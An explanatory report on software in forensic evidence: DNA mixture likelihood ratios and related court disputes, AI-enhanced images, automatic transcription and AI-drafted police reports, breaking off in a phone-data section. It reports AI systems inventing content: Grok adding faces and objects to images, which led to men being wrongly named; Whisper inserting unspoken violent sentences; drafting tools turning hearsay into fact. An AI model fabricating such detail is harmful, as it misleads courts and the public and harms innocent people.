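Probabilistic genotyping software gives each possible combination of profiles a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. STRmix, for example, tries a set of alleles for each contributor, along with an amount of DNA and a degree of decay. It calculates the peaks these values would produce and compares them with the real chart. Then it changes the values slightly, usually keeping changes that improve the fit, and repeats this many thousands of times. Combinations that fit the chart well come up often and receive high weights.

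The software then compares two propositions. For a mixture of two people, the prosecution's might be that the DNA came from the suspect and one unknown person, and the defence's that it came from two unknown people. The likelihood ratio (LR) is

LR = P(evidence | prosecution proposition) ÷ P(evidence | defence proposition),

where P means "the probability of" and the vertical bar means "if this is true". An LR above 1 favours the prosecution's proposition, and an LR below 1 favours the defence's.

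A made-up example with one locus shows how the weights enter the calculation. The victim's DNA accounts for the tall peaks, which leaves a clear peak at 15 and a small one at 14. The other contributor may have alleles 14 and 15, or may have two copies of 15 that produced stutter at 14. The software gives these explanations weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The suspect has 14 and 15. If each allele makes up 10% of those in the population, a random person has the pair 14 and 15 with probability 0.02 and two copies of 15 with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is then

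0.8 ÷ (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01) ≈ 44.

Without the doubt about stutter, the LR would have been 50. If the suspect had two copies of allele 15, it would have been about 11. The software multiplies the LRs for all the loci, which is why the final numbers get so large. Twenty loci with an LR of only 3 each give a combined LR of about 3.5 billion.

### Why a likelihood ratio is not the probability of guilt

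The LR describes how much the DNA should change someone's mind, so its effect depends on what they had reason to believe before. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × LR.

The prior odds compare the two propositions before anyone considers the DNA, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. Suppose, based on the other evidence, 10,000 other people are each as likely as the suspect to have left the DNA. The prior odds are 1 to 10,000. An LR of 1,000 raises the odds to 1 to 10, so the DNA is still probably someone else's. An LR of 1,000,000 raises them to 100 to 1.

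| Prior odds that the DNA is the suspect's | After an LR of 1,000 | After an LR of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 (99.9%) | 1,000,000 to 1 (99.9999%) |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 (9%) | 100 to 1 (99%) |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 (0.1%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |

The middle row depends on how many other people could get the same result. If the software's model is right, at most about one non-contributor in 1,000 will have an LR of 1,000 or more, so among 10,000 other people there may be as many as ten.

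Someone who hears "1,000 times more probable" and concludes that there is a 99.9% chance the DNA is the suspect's has unknowingly assumed the top row. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the probability of the evidence if a proposition is true with the probability of the proposition given the evidence. Butler and colleagues illustrate it with cows: a cow almost certainly has four legs, but a four-legged animal may well be a dog. In their example of faulty testimony, an expert might say that the results are a million times more likely to have come from Person X than from anyone else. The expert should say that the results are a million times more probable *if* the DNA came from X than *if* it came from another person.

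Verbal labels for LRs can also mislead. A US working group recommends a scale on which an LR of 1,000 counts as "moderate support". In the middle row of the table, that LR leaves a 91% chance that the DNA is not the suspect's.

Some critics want likelihood ratios kept out of criminal trials because the ratios seem to answer the jury's question. Sallavaci replies that these critics misunderstand what the expert's opinion covers. That reply holds only if the expert explains how the opinion differs from the jury's question and the jury understands the explanation.

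### What the analyst and the laboratory decide first

Butler and colleagues describe likelihood ratios as assigned rather than measured, and conclude that no sample has a "single, true likelihood ratio". Two competent analysts can enter different assumptions and get different ratios, and neither has necessarily made a mistake.

The analyst decides which propositions to compare. Butler and colleagues report a textbook example in which the peaks stayed the same and only the assumptions changed.

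| Assumption | LR |
|---|---|
| The victim is one of the two contributors | 4,143 |
| The other contributor is unknown, with no allowance for shared ancestry | 2,895 |
| The other contributor is unknown, with a 1% allowance for shared ancestry | 1,144 |
| If the DNA is not the suspect's, it may be his brother's | 8 |

An analyst can reasonably assume that a swab from the victim's own body contains the victim's DNA, and this assumption removes some of the ambiguity. The brother matters so much because siblings inherit many of the same alleles. The example used only two loci, and a full profile would usually give much larger numbers. Even then, an analyst who ignores a plausible brother can greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020) warn in *On the limitations of probabilistic claims about the probative value* that even a high LR may not support the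 prosecution's proposition. This can happen when the comparison leaves out a realistic alternative. For instance, the evidence may be far more probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did, but more probable still if his brother did.

The analyst must also estimate how many people contributed. An extra unknown person can account for peaks that don't fit, so adding one tends to move the LR towards 1. A true exclusion then looks weaker, and the LR may slightly favour an innocent person having contributed. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023) tried this on a real sample in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"*. With two contributors, the evidence was about 125,000 times more probable if the suspect had not contributed. With three, it was only 20 times more probable. STRmix can also treat the number of contributors as uncertain and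 combine the results, which made the evidence about 17,000 times more probable if the suspect had not contributed.

The laboratory sets the analytical threshold, the height below which it ignores peaks. A threshold that is too high excludes real alleles, and one that is too low leads the software to treat noise as DNA. The laboratory also chooses the population data used to estimate how rare each allele is, and supplies settings for how often drop-in and stutter occur.

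An analyst who makes these decisions after seeing the suspect's profile can fall into the circular reasoning that misled the fingerprint examiners in the Mayfield case. A small peak looks more real if the suspect has that allele. A careful analyst therefore decides which peaks are real and how many people contributed before looking at the suspect's profile. The analyst can then check the results at each locus against what the chart plainly shows. Kalafut and colleagues consider this check a vital part of interpreting any sample.

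### Whose DNA it is, and how it got there

Even a sound LR of a billion is evidence only about whose DNA is in the sample. Someone can pick up another person's skin cells in a handshake and leave them on a door the other person never touched. DNA may also have been on an object for days before the crime, or an officer's fingerprint brush may have carried it from another object. Butler and colleagues point out that a large bloodstain and a swab from a light switch can produce very similar LRs, although they may differ greatly in value as evidence.

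Forensic scientists deal with this by asking a separate question about what activity left the DNA. Suppose police find a man's DNA on the door handle of a burgled house that he had visited the day before, and the chance of finding it there is 60% if he committed the burglary and 50% if he only visited. The LR for the burglary would be 1.2, even if the LR for whose DNA it was were in the billions. These percentages are invented. Real ones are hard to find because they depend on the surface, the time that has passed and how much DNA the person sheds, and Butler and colleagues found large gaps in the research on such transfers.

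Analysts can't answer the second question with software that compares DNA profiles. A reviewer can ask where the item was, who handled it, and whether the DNA matches any police or laboratory staff. Laboratories need a database of their own staff's profiles for this last check.

### One plastic bag, two programs

In a federal drug case in California, the defendant asked for DNA tests on two packages. For one of them, a plastic bag, STRmix and its main American rival, TrueAllele, both favoured the conclusion that he had not contributed DNA, but to very different degrees. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, reported that STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if he had not contributed than if he had. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population.

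Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, traced the gap to differences in the programs' models, thresholds and estimates of how much DNA each person had left, and to an improvised rule in TrueAllele for some loci. TrueAllele's developer disputed much of this in a commentary on Thompson's article (Perlin, Butt and Wilson, 2024), which attributed the gap to the amount of data. The laboratory had used a threshold of 40 rfu for STRmix, whereas TrueAllele models the noise and doesn't need such a threshold. Perlin and his colleagues ran STRmix again at other thresholds.

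| Program and threshold | Peaks used | How many times more probable the evidence was if he had not contributed |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, 40 rfu (reported in the case) | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix, 20 rfu | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix, 10 rfu | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele | 210 | 1.2 million |

Perlin and colleagues concluded that more data gave more information. Their results broadly support this, although STRmix gave its strongest output at 20 rfu rather than at 10.

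Kalafut and colleagues, who include STRmix's developer John Buckleton, agreed that the inputs explained much of the gap. The 125,000 figure above comes from their test on this sample at 25 rfu. But they argued that such tests could not show which answer was better. Nobody knows who touched the bag, so two programs that agree may both be wrong.

The more practical disagreement was about what laboratories should do in future cases. Thompson advised them to repeat the analysis of such faint samples at several thresholds and report any large differences. Kalafut and colleagues answered that this would leave the analyst with a range of numbers and no way to choose among them, and would tempt people to pick the threshold that gave the LR they wanted. Thompson had agreed that changing a threshold to get a particular result would be unethical, and wanted the repeats only to test how robust the result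 was.

A laboratory could largely meet both concerns by deciding in advance which alternative settings it will run for every faint mixture, and reporting all the results. The court would hear more numbers, but it would also learn that a technical setting could change the answer a million-fold. No court had to deal with this in the California case. The prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence and offered a plea agreement, which the court accepted in March 2023.

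### People v. Hillary

In October 2011 someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors charged Oral Nicholas Hillary, who had been in a relationship with the boy's mother. Analysts excluded Hillary as a source of the DNA in every sample from the apartment that they could compare with his, except for scrapings from the fingernails of the boy's left hand, where they could neither include nor exclude him.

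Accounts of the TrueAllele result differ, though people often cite this case as one in which two programs contradicted each other. Judge Catena called the result inconclusive in the ruling on the evidence, *Decision and Order DNA Analysis Admissibility* (2016). Kalafut and colleagues quote a 2014 email in which Perlin reported "no statistical support for a match" and said most runs had counted against one. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, wrote in the news item *STRmix precluded as inadmissible DNA evidence in Hillary case* (2016) that the software had shown Hillary was not connected to the DNA evidence. A lack of support for a match is a weaker finding than an exclusion.

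The prosecution then turned to Buckleton, who used STRmix and reported an LR of 526,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor, with a lower bound of 335,000. The developers' account, STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, describes a mixture of about 100 parts of the boy's DNA to one part of someone else's. At the police laboratory's threshold of 50 rfu, eleven alleles corresponded to Hillary's and none were left unexplained.

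Perlin's critique for the defence, *STRmix v. Buckleton* (2016), objected that peaks between 30 and 50 rfu did not come from Hillary, and that STRmix would exclude him at a threshold of 30. Perlin put the mixture ratio at 250 to 1 and said that published tests of STRmix went no higher than 25 to 1. The STRmix developers answered that the police laboratory had validated the 50 rfu threshold, and that the LR was sensible given the eleven matching alleles. Cybergenetics' *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) later reported that changing the threshold had moved STRmix's LR a million-fold in this case too. The two sides sell competing products, which is a reason to give more weight to the points they agree on.

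The judge barred the STRmix result because the police laboratory had never validated the program on its own data. He accepted that STRmix was reliable in general, and he did not have to decide which program was right. Without validation data from the laboratory, Buckleton had taken settings from other sources. For example, he had set the drop-in rate to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Buckleton told the court that this was only the "next best practice". Hillary was acquitted at trial.

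A reviewer could have found the main weakness without examining any code by asking whether anyone had tested the program on this laboratory's data and on a mixture this uneven. New York courts still treat STRmix as accepted science. In December 2025, Gopee refused a defendant's request for a hearing on whether it is (*The People of the State of New York against Marvin Chartelain*).

### Faults in the code

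Software can also miscalculate. In December 2014, Queensland's health department drew attention to a case that exposed a coding fault in STRmix, and the press reported it the next year. The fault affected some mixtures of three or four people, when the analyst had assumed that a known person had contributed and an unknown contributor could have had the same profile as that person. STRmix (2016) said that the fault typically changed the LR by a factor of about ten, in either direction, and that the developers had issued a correction within a week.

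Laboratories then reviewed their old cases. South Australia found 15 affected calculations among about 17,000, all of which had overstated the evidence against the defendant. It reissued five statements. In the largest change, an LR fell from about 13 million to about 500,000. New Zealand's state laboratory found seven profiles among about 3,700 that needed review and reissued no statements. The developers said they knew of no false positives or retrials in Australia or New Zealand.

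Their statement gives no count for Queensland, where the fault was discovered. STRmix's *summary of miscodes*, a running list on the developers' website, says only that very few LRs changed "outside Queensland". So the rates from the other two laboratories may understate how often the fault occurred where analysts worked differently, for example by assuming more contributors.

By May 2024 the developers had listed fifteen faults that affected the LR. An outside laboratory found the first by repeating calculations by hand. Another could change the allowance for shared ancestry without warning, but the software printed the value it had used, so an attentive reviewer could have noticed the change. A third could occur when a counter passed about 2.1 billion, and could wrongly exclude a true contributor. The developers say the diagnostic figures that accompany each result should have alerted the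 analyst to this fault.

Most of the known faults changed the LR by less than a factor of ten, while the choice of threshold changed it by a factor of a million in the plastic bag case. An expert with limited time should therefore check the inputs first. But other faults may remain undiscovered, which is one reason defence lawyers ask to see the source code.

### What testing has covered so far

If no LR is uniquely correct, testers can check calibration instead of marking each answer right or wrong. They run many mixtures from known people and check whether an LR of 1,000 occurs about 1,000 times as often for contributors as for non-contributors. Kalafut and colleagues borrow an analogy with weather forecasters. When two forecasters disagree, we learn only that forecasts can differ, but we can judge whom to believe from a record of 1,000 past forecasts.

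*DNA Mixture Interpretation* began as an attempt to judge how reliable these methods are. After public comments on the 2021 draft, Butler and colleagues concluded that they could not make an overall judgment about reliability, because published validation studies lacked the detail outsiders would need to assess them. Several laboratories offered to show their data privately, but the reviewers declined because the public would have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. They also found that analysts' proficiency tests mostly use DNA from one person, or simple mixtures from two people with plenty of DNA. They still consider probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for working out whose DNA is in a mixture, provided that the laboratory has tested it on known samples as complex as the one in the case.

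The most direct comparison of the two main American programs is *A tale of two PG systems* (2024), which used 48 mock samples, each containing DNA from two to four people. STRmix and TrueAllele reached the same conclusion in about 91% of 152 comparisons. In 12 of the 14 disagreements, one program's result was inconclusive. In the other two, one program's result supported the conclusion that the person had contributed DNA, and the other's counted against it. Agreement was worse for people who left less than 100 picograms of DNA, and lowering STRmix's threshold to 10 rfu improved it. The overall agreement is reassuring about ordinary mixtures, but disputes in court tend to involve faint ones.

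*DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review from April 2026, similarly reports consistent results from STRmix in a study of 2,825 mixtures by 31 laboratories. STRmix and EuroForMix, a program whose code is public, generally gave LRs within a factor of ten of each other.

Machine learning now makes some of the decisions that come before the calculation. Sallavaci notes that developers have trained programs to estimate the number of contributors. Other programs read the raw signal. FaSTR DNA, a companion to STRmix, can use a neural network to help distinguish real alleles from artefacts, and recent versions of STRmix can use the probability that each peak is an artefact. This could reduce the dependence on a fixed threshold, which caused much of the trouble in the plastic bag case, but it also adds a step where errors can occur. The developers of STRmix list a fault in version 2.10 that could make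 these probabilities produce different LRs depending on whether the analyst ran the calculation in one stage or two. Testing each program separately could miss a fault like this, so laboratories need to validate the whole process from the raw signal to the final LR.

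## Sharpened images, automatic transcripts and drafted reports

Readers are less likely to ask how software produced a sharpened photograph or a transcript than how it produced a likelihood ratio, which looks like the result of a calculation. The photograph looks like any other photograph, and the transcript looks like a record of what people said. But tools that generate pictures or text can add details that no camera or microphone recorded, and these often look just like the real ones.

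### What sharpening can restore

Brightening a dark frame applies one formula to every pixel. A jacket slightly darker than the wall behind it stays darker, but the difference is easier to see. Conventional enlargement also follows a formula. If an analyst enlarges two neighbouring pixels with brightness 2 and 6 into four, the nearest-neighbour method copies the values to give 2, 2, 6, 6, and bilinear interpolation blends them to give 2, 3, 5, 6. Another analyst could calculate either result from the original two values.

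A learned upscaler also relies on other pictures. Its developers train a neural network on clear images and degraded copies, and the network learns which details usually go with which blurs. Given pixel values of 2 and 6, it might produce 2, 0, 9, 6, because sharp edges were common at such places in the training images. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers, Resch describes this as predicting detail rather than recovering detail that the sensor lost.

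The lost detail cannot be recovered because many different scenes produce the same blurred picture. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 9, and a poor camera records only the average of each block of four small squares.

| What was in front of the camera | Top two squares | Bottom two squares | Recorded pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vertical edge | 0, 9 | 0, 9 | 4.5 |
| A horizontal edge | 0, 0 | 9, 9 | 4.5 |
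| Nearly even grey | 4, 5 | 5, 4 | 4.5 |

In all, 670 different blocks average 4.5. A tiny picture of 8 by 8 such pixels could have come from 670⁶⁴ originals, a number with 181 digits. Nearly all would look like noise, but the rest would include a great many faces, with different noses and with or without a scar. No method can tell from this picture alone which face was the real one. Other frames of the same video may help, because they contain new measurements. The blurred picture can still rule out a person whose face could not have produced it.

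A sharper result can be less accurate. If a square is equally likely to be 0 or 9, a program that outputs the average, 4.5, is always off by 4.5. A program that must produce a realistic edge outputs either 0 or 9, so it is right half the time and off by 9 the other half. Its average squared error is twice as large. Resch reports a more general mathematical result from 2024, that the uncertainty of generative restoration rises as its pictures become more realistic, and at least doubles when they are perfectly realistic.

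### Washington v. Puloka

In 2024, a judge in Washington State had to decide whether a jury could see video processed in this way. Prosecutors had charged Joshua Puloka with murdering three people outside a sports bar in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone, but the video had heavy motion blur. Puloka claimed self-defence, and his lawyers wanted to show the jury a clearer version.

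They hired a videographer, who ran the film through Topaz Video AI and then through Adobe's editing software. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he said Topaz increased the resolution, sharpened the image and smoothed its edges. He did not know what videos its developers had trained it on, or whether it used generative AI. Topaz Labs advises against using its AI tools for forensic or legal work.

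The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, who testified that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. A conventional enlargement to the same size would have added just as many, but his other objections were stronger. According to CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka*, he said that objects had changed shape and colour, and that the process had removed traces of how the phone compressed the video. Phones save space by storing some frames in full and others as changes predicted from neighbouring frames. An analyst who can't tell the two kinds apart loses one way of checking whether a small movement is real. Fredericks contrasted Topaz with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic enlargement, which analysts have used for decades and can reproduce in different programs.

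Judge LeRoy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. Washington's courts apply the *Frye* test, which requires a new technique to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific community. The defence therefore had to show that forensic video analysts, not just film-makers, accepted the method. The judge also found that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and that arguing over the software would lead to a trial within the trial. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar* reported that both sides would use the original instead. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and he was sentenced to life without parole in June, according to Kent Reporter's *SeaTac man sentenced to life in 2021 Des Moines triple murder*.

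One trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, although Resch knew of no published American decision that had allowed generative enhancement as trial evidence. Reproducibility is also not enough to show that a picture is accurate, because a learned upscaler may produce the same invented detail every time if an analyst fixes the software version, the settings and the source of random numbers. A court also needs to know how often the tool gets such details wrong on comparable footage.

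A reviewer can sometimes spot generated detail without any knowledge of the software. Resch lists waxy skin, tattoos or lettering that change shape from frame to frame, and glasses that merge with a face. Subtle processing may leave no such signs, so their absence doesn't show that a picture is unaltered.

### Altered pictures during investigations

Most enhanced pictures never reach a judge, because people share them during an investigation. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in Utah in September 2025, the FBI published security camera images of a person of interest. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to improve them. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* found that Grok had given the man a different person's face and distorted the design on his shirt.

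A sheriff's office in Utah then posted one of these images, calling it "much clearer" than others in the media, and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared the image with the FBI's and found a watch and a bystander that were not in the original. When police published the arrested man's booking photograph, some people compared it with the altered image and concluded that police had the wrong man. A face invented by AI can therefore make people doubt a correct arrest, as well as lead police to an innocent person.

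On 7 January 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of X asked Grok to remove the mask from frames of a bystander's video, and Grok filled in the hidden part of the face (Tuquero, 2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*). Posts with the images named the agent as Steve Grove. This set off a wave of anger at two men with that name, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* (Brumfiel, 2026, *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*). Neither had any connection with the shooting. The shop owner resembles the generated face, but the origin of the name is unclear, so the image may not have led people to him.

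A mask is a harder problem than blur because the camera records nothing of the face behind it. If an investigator submitted an "unmasked" face as a probe image, the software would search for people who resembled the invented face. A high similarity score would be worthless as evidence about the agent, however accurate the search software was.

Later that month, immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. A senator displayed an AI-enhanced frame of the scene in the US Senate, and his office later said that staff had not realised it was altered. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that an agent's head and hands were missing and that a boot had become something like a jagged rock. *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (Goldhamer and Chopra, 2026) reported that the image led some people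 to claim that Pretti was holding a weapon. Verified footage showed that he was holding a phone, a difference that could decide whether the agents had a defence in a shooting inquiry.

Police have also altered pictures themselves, usually for publicity. In Westbrook, Maine, an officer asked ChatGPT to add a police badge to a photograph of seized drugs. Womack reported that the department posted the result by mistake and that commenters noticed malformed text. Officers in League City, Texas, used a design program to sharpen a blurry mugshot before publishing it, according to Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny*. Retaking the photograph at booking would have made the edit unnecessary. The department had no formal policy on AI.

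Police in Goodyear, Arizona, turn composites of suspects into realistic AI images. The officer who makes them told the press that the public pays more attention to them than to pencil drawings, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). That helps when police appeal for information. But a pencil drawing looks approximate, as a witness's memory is, while a realistic face has pores, wrinkles and an exact hairline that no witness described. People may rule out the real culprit because one of these details is wrong.

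### Words that nobody said

A transcription model converts sound into numbers, then writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the sound and on which words usually follow those already written. The usual wording matters more in a poor recording than in clear speech, where the sound largely determines the result. Suppose a muffled word fits "gun" and "gum" equally well, but "gun" followed the same words nine times as often in the training data. The model will probably write "gun", and readers of the transcript won't know that the recording doesn't favour either word.

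The model can also write whole sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's widely used model Whisper on more than 13,000 clips, many from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence. In one example Koenecke gives, a speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

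If the one per cent rate applied independently to each of 200 clips from a long interview, the chance of at least one invented passage would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of sixteen transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence about "my wife, whom I loved so much". Such an insertion is hard to catch by reading because it fits the subject.

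In more recent tests, how often Whisper invented words depended on the type of sound in the recording. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, gave Whisper's large-v3 version clips that contained no speech. It wrote words for 62% of the clips of room tone, 90% of those with other sounds and 97% of those with music. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a lower figure for the same version, 40.3%, from Barański and colleagues' *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). The two tests used different sounds, and Zolkepli turned off Whisper's routine for retrying doubtful passages, which may explain part of the gap.

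These rates are for audio where any transcribed word is an error, so they don't apply to an ordinary interview. Zolkepli also searched existing collections of recordings for obvious failures, such as words transcribed where a speech detector found no voice. The rate of such failures was 55% for clips from noisy YouTube videos, 2.9% for meetings recorded at a distance and 0.01% for carefully read speech. Recordings from streets and hidden microphones are unlikely to resemble read speech, so a vendor's accuracy figure from clean audio is a poor guide to how well a tool will transcribe them. The search would have missed most cases where the tool inserted fluent text that nobody spoke into the middle of real speech.

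Other speech recognisers besides Whisper also invent text. In tests reported in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise files, compared with 4.5% for the system the paper proposed. Developers can reduce the amount of invented text by training on audio without speech, but Zolkepli found that this alone may cause a model to leave out real words.

| Model | Clips of silence for which it wrote words | Spoken phrases it recovered |
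|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| A Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version, also trained on spoken examples of commonly invented phrases | 2.4% | 82.7% |

An investigator needs both columns because a model that rarely adds a threat nobody made may still omit a suspect's denial, and readers are even less likely to notice missing words than added ones. The third row shows that developers can improve both measures at once, although that version still produced words for 48% of a set of real recordings without voices.

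A wrong transcript can also influence people who go back to the recording. When an unclear sound fits several wordings, a listener who has just read one of them tends to hear it, much as a garbled song lyric becomes clear once we read the words. The listener then sincerely reports that the recording confirms the transcript. The fingerprint examiners in the Mayfield case made a similar mistake. A reviewer should therefore write down what they hear, including the parts they can't make out, before reading the machine's version. The Justice Speakers Institute notes that automated transcripts sometimes replace recordings in court, so juries never hear the originals.

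### Police reports drafted by software

Some police officers now start their reports from a software-written draft. Draft One, a product of the body camera maker Axon, uses the camera's audio to generate a narrative of the incident. The officer edits the narrative, adds what the recording lacks, and adopts it as the official report.

Each step can introduce errors. The transcript may attribute a remark to the wrong person or include speech from a television in the room. The language model may turn "she says he hit her" into "he hit her". Audio doesn't capture smells, gestures or facial expressions, which often provide the grounds for an arrest. An officer who reads the draft before recalling the incident may come to remember events as the draft describes them, and can then defend a mistake under cross-examination while believing it is true.

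A court in Phoenix, Arizona, recently had to decide how much weight to give such a report. A state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera on Interstate 10 on 29 October 2026 on suspicion of drunk driving. The trooper reported a car travelling at over 100 mph, a smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes, open containers and six out of six signs of intoxication in an eye test. The report ended with a notice that a program called Truleo AI had helped to generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's account. By that description, the report was not drafted from body camera audio.

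Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released Quidera. According to ABC15, Fenzel noted in the order that the trooper's original account was not included, so the court could not tell whether the trooper or the software had written the allegations. Fenzel was therefore "unable to determine probable cause at this time". Fenzel did not find any statement false or end the case, and prosecutors later charged Quidera.

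The Arizona Department of Public Safety told Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, that troopers may use AI only as an aid, after approved training, and remain responsible for the report. They must check the draft against body camera footage and other evidence, verify times, names, places and actions, and correct any errors. A supervisor must then review the report. A trooper who followed these rules would catch many mistakes. But the notice on Quidera's report did not mention a comparison with the footage, and the court had no other way to know whether anyone had made one.

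Fenzel raised the same concern about a report from Gilbert, Arizona, where police had used Draft One after a domestic disturbance on 12 November. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that he found no probable cause for the most serious charge because the narrative lacked facts needed to establish the offence. He found probable cause for the lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because the report didn't explain how much AI had contributed. Gilbert officers and supervisors must also review each draft. The department said it knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns.

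Two days before that arrest, the county prosecutor's office had sent police a sample disclosure in which the officer declares that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts. An officer may be able to sign this truthfully if a program tidied up their notes, but it would be hard to do so if software drafted the report from a recording.

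Even a better disclosure would not have answered Fenzel's question, because he needed something to compare the report with. Neither the sample nor the two departments' descriptions of their rules mentions keeping the first draft. If the officer's account, the software's draft and the final text are all kept, anyone can see at which stage each statement was added. This record matters because nobody can question the software about a sentence it added, as they could question an officer about a sentence the officer wrote. Some officers may still see keeping every version as an unfair extra burden.

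### Legitimate uses and what to record

None of this rules out software for routine work. Conventional brightening can reveal a number plate that the camera recorded, and a rough transcript can help an investigator find the few relevant minutes in 200 hours of calls. The investigator then listens to those minutes and relies on the recording. The transcript is less reliable for showing that something was not said, because a search for a name will miss every place where the model left it out or misspelt it. A drafting program can correct an officer's grammar without adding facts.

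An expert who uses these tools should leave enough material for another expert to repeat the work and see where the output differs from the source.

| Output | What to keep | What to write down | What another expert can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced picture | The original file and every processed version | Software version, settings, order of steps, rejected attempts | Whether a disputed detail is in the original |
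| Transcript | The recording and the machine's first text | Model version, settings, each human correction | Whether anyone speaks the disputed words |
| Drafted report | The recording, the officer's own account, the first draft and the final text | Who changed what, and when | Where each statement came from |

The original should be the file as the device saved it, since a copy exported for playback may already have lost detail. Resch advises defence lawyers to ask for the rejected attempts as well, and to ask why the analyst chose the final one. If an analyst tried six settings and kept the one in which the blurred man looked most like the suspect, the suspect's face has influenced the evidence, even if every step is reproducible.

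The expert can also validate the procedure. To check a method for reading number plates, for example, the expert can film known plates with the same camera, at the same distance and in similar light, process the footage with the same settings, and count how often the result is wrong. If the software turns blurred plates into sharp but incorrect ones, the expert should report that the plate in the case is unreadable.

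## Phone and computer data: parsing software and language models

A record on a phone, unlike an invented face or sentence, usually starts from real data that the device stored, such as a time, a web address or the name of a mobile phone tower. Errors enter when software, and then people, turn that data into a statement about what somebody did. Each stage passes on its result without the uncertainty, so an earlier mistake looks like a fact at the next stage.

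### From stored bytes to a statement about a person

*Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) used a Samsung phone prepared for a training competition as test material. One of the phone's databases contained the value 1617477858090 among unreadable characters. A parser has to interpret this as a count of milliseconds since the start of 1970 in universal time, which gives 19:24:18 on 3 April 2021, or 15:24:18 on the US East Coast.

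If the parser treated the number as microseconds, it would give the date as 19 January 1970, and anyone would spot the mistake. Probably nobody would notice if it failed to adjust for daylight saving and gave the time as 14:24:18.

| Layer | What it holds | A possible error | What the next reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | 1617477858090 | Newer data has overwritten part of the record | A record that looks complete |
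| Database entry | The number, in a named field | The field's name suggests the wrong event | A labelled event |
| Parser output | 15:24:18, 3 April 2021 | Wrong unit or time zone | An exact time |
| Timeline | Google Drive, 15:24:18 | The time belongs to another app | A dated use of Google Drive |
| Summary | "User logged into Google Drive" | The app connected by itself, or someone else had the phone | Something the suspect did |

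Someone who reads only the summary cannot find an error in the layers below it. In the next three cases, the error was in a parser, in the meaning of a database field, and in a conversion program.

### Casey Anthony: 84 visits or one

In 2011 Florida prosecutors tried Casey Anthony for the murder of her two-year-old daughter, Caylee. They said she had visited a web page about chloroform 84 times, which suggested that she had planned the killing. Her lawyer, Jose Baez, suggested instead that a joke about chloroform on a former boyfriend's MySpace page had prompted the search, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Casey Anthony trial*. That would explain one visit more easily than 84.

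The number came from a deleted Firefox history file in the Mork format, which its developers found hard to parse. The sheriff's office first examined the file in August 2008 with the program NetAnalysis, which showed one visit. That version could not adjust times for daylight saving, so the examiner tried a second program, CacheBack, which at first recovered nothing. Its developer, John Bradley, worked on the problem for a few nights, and the program then produced 8,557 records, including the chloroform page with a count of 84. Bradley identifies the version as 2.8 RC2 in his account, *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial*, published by Forensic Focus. "RC" usually stands for "release candidate", a version still being tested.

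After the trial, Craig Wilson, the developer of NetAnalysis, obtained the file and decoded the two relevant records by hand. Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies* (2011) sets out each field in those records.

| Field | MySpace home page | Chloroform page |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | 26 December 2007 | 21 March 2008, 15:16:34 |
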